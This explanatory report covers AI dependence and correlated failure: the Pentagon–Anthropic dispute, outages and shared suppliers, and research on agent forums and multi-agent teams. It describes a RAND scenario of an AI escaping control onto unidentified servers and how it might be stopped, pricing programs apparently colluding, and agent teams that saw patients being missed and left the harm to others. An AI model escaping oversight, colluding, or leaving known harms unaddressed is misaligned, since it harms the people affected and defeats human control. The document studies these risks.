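The government kept dealing with Anthropic in the meantime. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around then. She takes this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. It may also mean that they had nothing else as good for the job.

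### Who depended on whom

Anthropic had less immediate leverage over the department than the word "veto" suggests, because it could withhold the next model but could not switch off the current one. A refusal would have affected the department gradually, as its copy of Claude became outdated.

The department's hold over Anthropic was stronger, though little of it came from the department's own spending. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the designation and the bans could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, at least twenty times as much. Most of that loss would come from other customers, since companies that sell to the Pentagon would give up Claude to keep the Pentagon's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and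 Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin had suspended the bans by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what effect they would have had.

Contractors depended on the Pentagon's business, and many had built Claude into their products, but they had no say in the dispute. Their trade associations told Lin of terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray". Contractors also had trouble finding out what the rule was. Hegseth had forbidden all business with Anthropic, but *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers said in court that under the first designation contractors could still use Claude for other clients, and even to write software for a military system. After the September ruling, lawyers at the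 firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Cautious companies may well do so, even where the law doesn't require it.

### Authority to stop and ability to stop

Throughout the dispute, everyone agreed that the department had the authority to stop using Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the removal, and Lin's ruling against the government did not require the government to keep Claude. But the department's ability to stop without serious loss probably varied from one system to another.

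Several signs suggest that removing Claude would have hurt the department. It gave itself six months, then extended that period, and it provided for exemptions. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the changeover, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Such a threat would be unusual if the government could easily do without Claude. On the other hand, Trump wrote that the government did not need Claude, Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and six months is not long for a change across the whole US military. Lin's order contains an estimate of Anthropic's losses but not of what removal would cost the department. Lin also notes that the government never explained which milder measures it had considered, such as removing Claude only from certain systems.

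The appeals court described Hegseth's decision as "a clean break", but the military could keep using the model for six months, and exemptions would keep it longest where people relied on it most. That is reasonable when the complaint is about a contract. If the department had instead discovered that a model had a secret loyalty or was pursuing its own goals, six months would be a very long time to keep using it, and the exempted uses would be the worst places to leave it.

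Claude was also easy to remove in some ways, because the supplier cooperated, the installed copies could not change, and a rival was ready to take over. If the rival's model had shared the same fault, or a cloud host that both used had failed, the Pentagon would have had no working replacement. An institution can test in advance how well it would cope without a model by switching it off for a day and seeing which work stops. The president ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to cut its dependencies on Claude, and three days later, on 2 March, the department told its staff to "understand dependencies" on it.

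## When shared networks fail: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

The Pentagon could replace Claude because rival models were still working. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable at the same time, although different companies make them and neither model had a fault. Both companies relied on Cloudflare, which runs a network between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare receives requests to a site, blocks attacks and unwanted bots, and passes the rest on. It is therefore a shared supplier, a company or facility that several apparently separate AI services rely on.

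### One bad file

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Cloudflare's bot filter is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a person or a program sent each request. It gets the list of traits to consider, or "features", from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. After the change, the query also returned a second set of records for the same data, so the file listed features more than once. The traffic software had reserved memory for 200 features, which seemed ample because the filter used only about 60. When a file arrived with more than 200, the software crashed instead of continuing with the previous file. Cloudflare does not explain how a file that had roughly doubled in size went from about 60 features to more than 200.

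Cloudflare sends each new file to its whole network within minutes to keep up with bots, because attackers change tactics quickly. The faulty file therefore spread everywhere before engineers could catch it in one place.

The engineers took a long time to find the cause. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so at first some runs produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on another company's machines and does not depend on Cloudflare. This was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to suspect that an attacker was targeting both.

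Customers began to see errors at 11:20 or 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times). At 14:24 engineers stopped the production of new files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic with an older file. Full recovery took until 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

The outage also made it harder for customers to work around the problem. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, failed to load. Cloudflare's own login page uses Turnstile, so most customers who were not already logged in could not open the control panel, where they might have changed their settings. After the main repair, so many people tried to log in at once that they overloaded the panel for most of an hour.

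Some customers avoided the errors by luck, because Cloudflare had not yet moved them from an old version of its traffic software to the new one. The old version instead gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marked them as likely bots, so sites that used the score to block bots turned away real people. Customers on the old version who didn't use the score were unaffected.

Cloudflare's account names no AI services, but ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring business, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the social network X among the companies affected. Its measurements showed that connections were working, because servers answered with error messages, and it places the failures at the point where the bot filter tried to assess a request. The fault did not affect the data centres that run ChatGPT and Claude, so the models were almost certainly still running but receiving fewer requests.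 A business that used Claude through Amazon's cloud, without going through Cloudflare, probably noticed nothing.

### The layers under a chatbot

A message to a chatbot passes through several layers, and a fault in any of them looks much the same to the person typing.

| Layer | What it does | Do rival chatbots share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their data centre | Do the calculations | Often. Most developers use Nvidia chips, and some rent a competitor's data centre. |
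| Cloud host | Rents out machines, storage and software to run them | Often. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each host several developers. |
| Network delivery | Carries requests to the service and filters out attacks | Often, as with Cloudflare. |
| Login | Checks who the user is | Mostly not, though rivals may buy the same security tools. |
| Model | Turns the message into a reply | Not between developers, but thousands of apps may rent one model. |

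Faults in private layers are common. In July 2026 OpenAI changed how it routed web traffic and accidentally sent too much of it to too few servers, which made ChatGPT's website unavailable to many users for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). In August a mismatch between two login settings, which OpenAI also attributed to one of its own updates, locked some users out for half an hour. Neither fault could have affected Claude, because both were in OpenAI's own systems.

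Suppliers caused some longer outages. On 23 July a company that provides infrastructure to OpenAI made a mistake during network maintenance and disrupted traffic in one region. Service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic defences against attacks disrupted it again, so the incident lasted nearly seven hours. On 28 August a fault at a cloud provider interrupted Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of Anthropic's agent products, for about three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026).

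A supplier's fault can also combine with a fault in a customer's own systems. Anthropic says in its report on an October 2025 outage, *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, that an error at a supplier exposed an unexpected problem in its own systems, which slowed recovery. Another customer of the same supplier might have recovered sooner.

### What a second service is worth

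Suppose a firm uses one AI service and keeps another as a backup, and each is available 99.9% of the time. Each is then down for 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours. If the two have separate suppliers and fail independently, the fraction of time when both are down is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that both use one supplier, whose failures cause half of each service's downtime. The supplier takes both down together for 0.05% of the time, and their private faults occasionally overlap as well:

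0.0005 + (0.0005 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.0005

Both of the firm's services are now down at the same time for about 4.4 hours a year, 500 times as long as before. The shared supplier causes nearly all of that, and overlapping private faults add only eight seconds. Each service still works 99.9% of the time, so the firm could not see the difference by checking each service's record separately. Even if the supplier caused just 1% of each service's downtime, both would be down together for nearly six minutes a year, eleven times as long as with separate suppliers.

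Real services fall short of 99.9% uptime, which would allow 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days. Notebookcheck reports roughly 8 and 13 hours of downtime over 90 days for two large AI services. If their outages were independent, both services would be down at the same time for about three minutes per 90 days on average (8 × 13 / 2,160 hours).

### Three chatbots down on one morning

On 3 September 2026 Grok, Claude and ChatGPT were all down together for 93 minutes, by the calculation of Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies' logs and statements give these times, in UTC:

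| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that ChatGPT's error began around 14:43, but the company's public log, as copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), begins at 14:58. Using the later time would shorten the overlap to 78 minutes. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and Cloudflare had reported no major problem either, so nobody has shown that one failure caused all three outages.

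The evidence of a link between Grok and Claude is better. Their logged outages began four minutes apart, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. SpaceXAI did not name them, but Anthropic is one of its partners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's first large Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the second.

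A shared failure in Memphis is the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages, but neither company has confirmed it, and other details fit it less well. One Claude model had already failed for about 20 minutes before the main outage. The log copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Anthropic identified a cause within 15 minutes but did not state it, and that Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic might have moved its work from Memphis to other data centres, or it might have had a separate fault.

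ChatGPT's failure may well have been a coincidence. Suppose a service has four two-hour outages in 90 days, and a rival has a three-hour outage in the same period. An outage at the first service will overlap the rival's if it starts within a five-hour window, from two hours before the rival's outage begins until it ends. The chance of an overlap is about 4 × 5 / 2,160, or just under 1%. If rivals together have twenty such outages a year, an overlap should happen by chance about once every five years. Real overlaps are probably more frequent, because engineers tend to change software during the same working hours, when customers also tend to use it most. People who cannot reach one chatbot may also crowd onto another, though OpenAI did not mention a surge in demand.

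A run of failures in November 2026 is another reason for caution. Within about a week, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed, and network trouble halted flights across the United States. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the incidents had little in common. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received nearly 6 million problem reports in the United States that week, the most in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people generally mistake coincidences for conspiracies. Cloudflare's engineers had made a similar mistake when their status page went down.

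For a firm that relies on switching between chatbots, the cause matters mainly in choosing a backup. If a failure in Memphis brought down both Grok and Claude, Grok would be a poor choice as a Claude user's only backup. If the two outages coincided by chance, almost any second service would do, and a third would help even more.

### How few suppliers there are

Customers can rarely see which suppliers two AI services share. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to work out these connections from public documents. They searched Google for the partnerships, investments and other deals of 36 developers of large models, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and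 37,472 ties. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were right on every point checked, four had sources they could not check, and one had the wrong status.

The table shows how unevenly the ties between companies are spread.

| Kind of tie | Companies | Share held by the most connected tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
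| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares. If 18 companies had equal shares, it would be 18 × (1/18)², or about 0.055. The 740 companies in chips and computing score 0.054, so their ties are about as concentrated as if 18 companies shared them equally.

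These are shares of documented ties, not of sales, and a tie can be anything from a pilot project to a contract for a whole data centre. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties, partly because all five were among the 36 names the team searched for. Cen and colleagues think concentration by revenue would probably be higher, and they conclude that concentration is rising. The share held by the most connected tenth has grown since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which by itself would suggest falling concentration.

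A count of ties is also a poor guide to how much harm a supplier's failure would do. The chipmaker TSMC, despite its near-monopoly, ranks eighth among chip and computing companies by number of links to other clusters of companies, with 27 compared with Nvidia's 165. It ranks first only on a measure of how far up the supply chain a company sits. Cloudflare is not among the 15 most connected organisations, because a routine subscription to a network service rarely makes the news. To find the shared layer that failed in November 2025, a researcher would have to ask each AI company whom it pays to carry its traffic.

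Insurers can cover many firms cheaply as long as the firms don't all claim at once, so they have an interest in whether AI systems could fail together. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a report by the university and Zurich Insurance Group on weaknesses that seemingly independent AI systems share. It warns that a failure could spread across many businesses and whole industries. The Cloudflare outage shows that failures can spread through a shared network, though it lasted hours and most firms could wait for service to return. Different models may also make the same mistakes, which would cause losses even while every service stayed online.

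### Cutting the connection on purpose

A supplier can also withdraw its service deliberately. When Anthropic rented the first Memphis site, Musk reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, which makes the clause a new supply risk for Anthropic. The clause could also be a safeguard, since it lets a company other than the developer stop some copies of the AI. But the supplier is a competitor, so it might use this power for the wrong reasons, and it can withdraw only its own machines.

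Blocking a chatbot's website or login cuts off its users but leaves the model running. An AI agent could continue a task inside the data centre, or reach other systems through connections that don't pass through the blocked service. To stop the agent, someone has to shut down the machines or the program that runs it, which is easy if the developer controls every copy and wants to stop it, but much harder if copies are running on machines that nobody has identified.

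Michael Vermeer examined that situation for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He imagined an AI that had escaped human control and spread to computers around the world, and considered three responses: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and using specialised AI systems to fight it. He concluded that existing tools might not work, that each response would be hard to carry out or could do great harm, and that governments need to plan in advance.

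The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by different organisations, and it was designed to route traffic around breaks. Shutting it all down would require cooperation between governments and companies, which have no agreed plan for doing so. Even after a complete shutdown, copies of an AI could keep running on their own machines, though cut off from one another. Meanwhile, people would lose payments, deliveries and much of their ability to organise a response. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could destroy power grids across a continent without reliably reaching every computer. Releasing a specialised AI against the copies might do less damage, but people would have to be able to control it.

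Vermeer's scenario is deliberately close to the worst case. Before an AI has spread, its developer or host can shut it down with little harm to anyone else. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks the growth of the Memphis sites partly through satellite images. But a copy of a large model needs only a couple of servers, and far too many rooms contain a couple of servers for anyone to monitor them by satellite. The harm a shutdown would do therefore depends heavily on how little hardware a dangerous AI could run on.

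The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives some idea of the harm to people. At 12:33 local time the Spanish grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60% of what the country was using, and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal went dark. Rescuers got about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Card payments failed, and many mobile phone masts stopped when their batteries ran out. Internet traffic fell to about a fifth of the previous week's level in Spain and a tenth in Portugal, according to Cloudflare. At least seven people died from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. Spain's main business federation put the cost at about €1.6 billion.

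Nearly all customers had power again by the next morning. A large data centre with working generators could have run on its diesel reserve throughout, but households and most phone masts have no such reserve. If a government cut power to a whole region to stop an AI, people there would lose light, water pumps and telephones well before the AI lost electricity, and the cut would have to last several times as long as the Iberian one. Cutting off a whole region would make sense only if nobody knew which buildings to disconnect.

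A worldwide power cut would also be harder to reverse. Power stations generally need some outside electricity to start, and Spain got part of what it needed from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running.

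## Moltbook: how many of the agents acted without people

Moltbook, an internet forum that opened on 28 January 2026, was meant for AI agents to post on while people watched, but people could pose as agents. Many posts read as if the agents had begun to organise themselves, and researchers have since tried to work out how many of the agents were acting without a person telling them what to do.

### An alarming first week

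Matt Schlicht, one of Moltbook's founders, had an AI assistant write the forum's code. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to the files and accounts on someone's computer. After an owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent visits the forum at intervals, reads some posts and may write one.

According to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In their posts, the agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion called "Crustafarianism", declared humanity obsolete and seemed to propose a secret language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". A cryptocurrency launched alongside the forum rose by more than 1,800% in a day. Anyone who shared Yudkowsky's worry that AIs might agree among themselves to exclude humans could see the posts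 as an early attempt to do so.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots of Moltbook either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. One person could register any number of agents, and could also post under an agent's name, because Moltbook did not check whether an AI had written a post. Wiz concluded that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

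The ratio of 88 agents to one owner is misleading because most of the registered agents never posted. By 10 February, Li had found 55,932 agents that had written something and 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner. Ownership also doesn't show who wrote the posts. Someone with 88 agents might have typed every message or left the agents to post unattended.

### How the timing test works

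Li tried to tell from the times of posts whether agents were acting without people. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer its developers call a "heartbeat". Li assumes that agents check Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. An owner's instructions to post will come at irregular times and make the gaps between posts uneven.

Li put each agent's posts in order and measured the gaps between them. Comments did not count, because an agent may comment at any time when another agent mentions it. Li then calculated the coefficient of variation:

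coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their average. Dividing by the average puts hourly and daily posters on the same scale. Here are two invented agents, each with five posts in 16 hours:

| | Left on a timer | Prompted by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Times of posts | 00:00, 04:00, 08:00, 13:00, 16:00 | 20:00, 21:00, 22:00, 23:00, noon the next day |
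| Gaps in hours | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 13 |
| Average gap | 4 | 4 |
| Squared differences from the average | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 9, 9, 9, 81 |
| Standard deviation | √(2/4) = 0.71 | √(108/4) = 5.20 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.30 |

Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 (regular posting) as a sign that the agent runs by itself and one above 1 (irregular posting) as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify, so the test identified fewer than 3% of all agents as regular.

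Li used a shutdown to check the method. Moltbook went offline to repair its security and returned on 3 February, after about 44 hours by Li's count. It had cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Owners who were actively prompting their agents should have noticed this first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

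Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to people. None came from an agent that posted at clearly regular intervals, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### What else makes timing irregular

People probably prompted many of the agents, but Li's test cannot show how many. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts regular posting as good evidence of automation but points out that irregular posting has many causes besides a person prompting the agent. The laptop running the agent may shut down, the owner may run out of credit with the model's developer, or the forum may limit how often the agent can post.

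An agent may also wake on time and post nothing. Suppose it wakes every four hours and, with no help from anyone, posts on a random half of its visits. Its coefficient would be √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. To count as regular, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a timer of 30 minutes rather than four hours, which would give an agent many more visits to skip.

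The shutdown creates a bigger problem, because it can make a perfectly punctual agent count as irregular. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours while the forum is offline, and has 20 gaps in all, the average gap is 6 hours, the standard deviation is 8.7 hours and the coefficient is 1.45. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap that the shutdown caused. Leaving that gap in also weakens the check, because agents that came back quickly had probably posted before the shutdown, so their records would contain the gap, while those of agents that joined later would not.

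When Li looked at four days at a time, 9.2% of active agents were regular from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% on 3–6 February and 39.3% on 7–10 February, compared with 15.3% for the whole period. The shutdown gap cannot explain the low share in the first four days, but that share fits Li's view that people were busy prompting their agents while Moltbook was in the news.

Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors. It has some inconsistencies. The start and end times it gives for the shutdown are 68 hours apart, and it counts comments from 2 February, when the forum was supposedly offline. The "overall" share of irregular agents is 36.9% in one place and 54.8% in another. In one passage, the agents on timers return before the ones that people operated, which is the reverse of the main finding.

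Li also searched the posts for signs of human direction, such as advertising and phrases that suggest a completed task. These signs were no more common among irregular agents than among regular ones. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. It could equally mean that one of the two measures does not capture human influence.

The origins of the viral themes are weak evidence too. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six agents that posted them first. If 15.3% of agents are regular, four agents chosen at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

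One of the four seems to be Dominus, an agent that wrote an early post called "Error Correction is Everywhere". Li counts the post's author as irregular and calls its content "consistent with careful human composition". But Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after another comment. Software must have sent those comments, though a person might still have told it what to write about.

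Hostility to people fell from 0.43% of posts before the restart to 0.06% after it, which would make sense if a few owners had prompted it and did not return. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested to every agent, also became almost four times rarer. Evidently a theme could fade even if it had not depended on particular people prompting it.

### Institutions with little conversation

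Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied what 27,269 agents did together over nine days and took the agents more at face value. They report in the abstract that governments, economies, tribes and organised religion emerged within three to five days. Part of their evidence is a count of mentions, with 99,952 for governance and 19,988 for religion, but frequent mentions of government don't show that the agents had one.

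Zhang and colleagues also found little real interaction between agents. Only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, meaning that the second agent also responded to the first. Almost nine in ten comments answered a post rather than another comment. The quarter of agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted with 38% fewer other agents than the next quarter. About 14% of the agents seemed to belong to groups each controlled by a single operator.

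Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same over 40 days. Reciprocity was 3.3%, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and 91.4% of agents that started a thread never returned to it. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and found that the agents' overall activity resembled human activity in some ways. A few agents wrote most of the posts, and interest in each post soon faded.

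The agents influenced one another, even without much conversation. Lewis traces the spread of *isnad*, the term in Islamic scholarship for the chain of people who passed on a saying. On 29 January AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, suggested it as a model for checking information. Another agent, eudaemon_0, soon adopted AI-Noon's religious vocabulary and helped to popularise it. Within eleven days the word had appeared in more than 4,600 posts and comments by other agents, and over two-thirds of those posts and comments named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0.

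These agents were therefore not isolated. But AI-Noon's instructions included prayer reminders and Sufi teachings, so the idea probably came partly from a person's choices. Researchers can separate such causes more easily in controlled experiments, where they write the instructions themselves.

### Acting unprompted and being independent

Even perfectly regular posting would show only that software sent the posts. Four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments Li first collected, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li thinks one person ran all four accounts.

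An agent that nobody prompts still follows instructions that people wrote. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, calls this "delegated agency" because owners' files set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints instructions for an agent to fetch the 25 newest posts, find three that interest it and comment, so the agent picks the posts but a person decided that it should comment.

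Moltbook's operators had even wider influence than the owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that agents regularly download a checklist from Moltbook's server and carry it out. The operators changed the instructions six times in 40 days. Agents responded at once to limits on posting, but did not follow advice such as staying on topic until the operators made it a step in the checklist. A redesign in March halved daily posts. Thousands of agents with different owners depended on one company for both their instructions and the forum.

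The shutdown is better evidence of dependence than the timing of any post. Even an agent that had posted regularly could not return until its owner reconnected it. Of the 629 agents that Li classed as regular in the first days of the study, 474 posted nothing in the later period. Li suspects that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. All 629 also needed someone to pay for the model and keep a computer running. In Mohseni's bargaining model, their independence would be close to zero, even if nobody had told them what to post.

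Outward behaviour could also make an AI look less independent than it is. If an AI controlled its own schedule and varied the times of its posts, Li's test would count it as human-influenced. To find out how much an agent needs people, someone has to withdraw human help and see what stops working.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and hired its founders for its AI research division, according to Reuters's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). In a post quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah praised the forum's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry can help people find out who is responsible for a harmful agent, but it doesn't show whether the owner told the agent to act or is still watching it. At the time of the sale, Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, and owners had verified just under 200,000 of them, according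 to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. By June the forum listed about 2.9 million agents, and owners had still verified only 7% of them.

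## Experiments with groups of AI agents

In a controlled experiment, researchers can give the same task to one agent and to a team and compare the results, which they can't do on Moltbook. Two studies from autumn 2026 made this comparison with agents that behave acceptably alone. The teams did worse in most of the tests, often because each agent left a problem to the others or acted before it had read their messages.

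### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule for letting an ambulance pass, which is to pull over to the right, and another on an Indian rule, which is to pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

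Agents are in conflict when their goals partly differ and they reach an outcome that is worse for at least one of them, and better for none, than another they could have reached. Overfishing a shared lake is a conflict in this sense, as is a war. In a 2024 test of 15 language models, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best model, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

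In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt self-adjusting pricing software around 2017. Profit margins then rose by 9% at stations with local competitors, and by 28% in areas with just two stations. Stations without a nearby rival saw no rise, so economists suspect that the programs had learned not to undercut one another. If so, programs can collude without exchanging messages, by reacting to each other's prices, though this is far from AI systems siding together against people.

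The language models in these examples are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests that it has not disappeared. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because they would be better at pursuing their own side's interests.

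### When safety is nobody's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records. The researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 described patients with sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies.

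The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can meet both, so the agents have to choose how much safety to give up. A budget of $100,000 for 100 patients covers at most 14 treatments (14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000), so a program that stays within it misses at least half of the sepsis cases.

In one version of the experiment, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coder agents, which could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

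With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, a difference of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second task. The agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, with no more than 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. The false articles tended to attract the most views, so these goals conflicted too. Only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine, so a full list had to include at least five false ones and no program could have met the safety goal, but the comparison between team and single agent still holds. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between the two this time, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore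 can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. The table shows how many percentage points some of these changes added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
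| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Publish a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the whole program and could edit anyone's part. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, but the lead alone made almost no difference on the news task. The effects of the group chat varied widely. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview recovered 54 of the roughly 60 points it had lost, but Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with the chat than without it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either.

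The last result fits the explanation Srinivasan and colleagues prefer, diffusion of responsibility, which is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present. To look for it, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' records and check whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some coders saw the harm but said nothing, or said that another agent should deal with it.

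They then calculated how much of the single agent's advantage would remain between runs that were alike in these three behaviours. On the sepsis task, the advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. On the news task they account for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. The model that read the records could also see each run's final score, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

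Splitting up the work was enough to cause the sepsis gap. The coders could not mislead or corrupt one another by message, and letting them communicate sometimes helped. But a team whose members can talk may still do worse than a single agent. In a third task, eleven or twelve agents discussed and wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, as judged by another Claude model. Adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The original gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most newer models.

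### One agent for everyone, or one each

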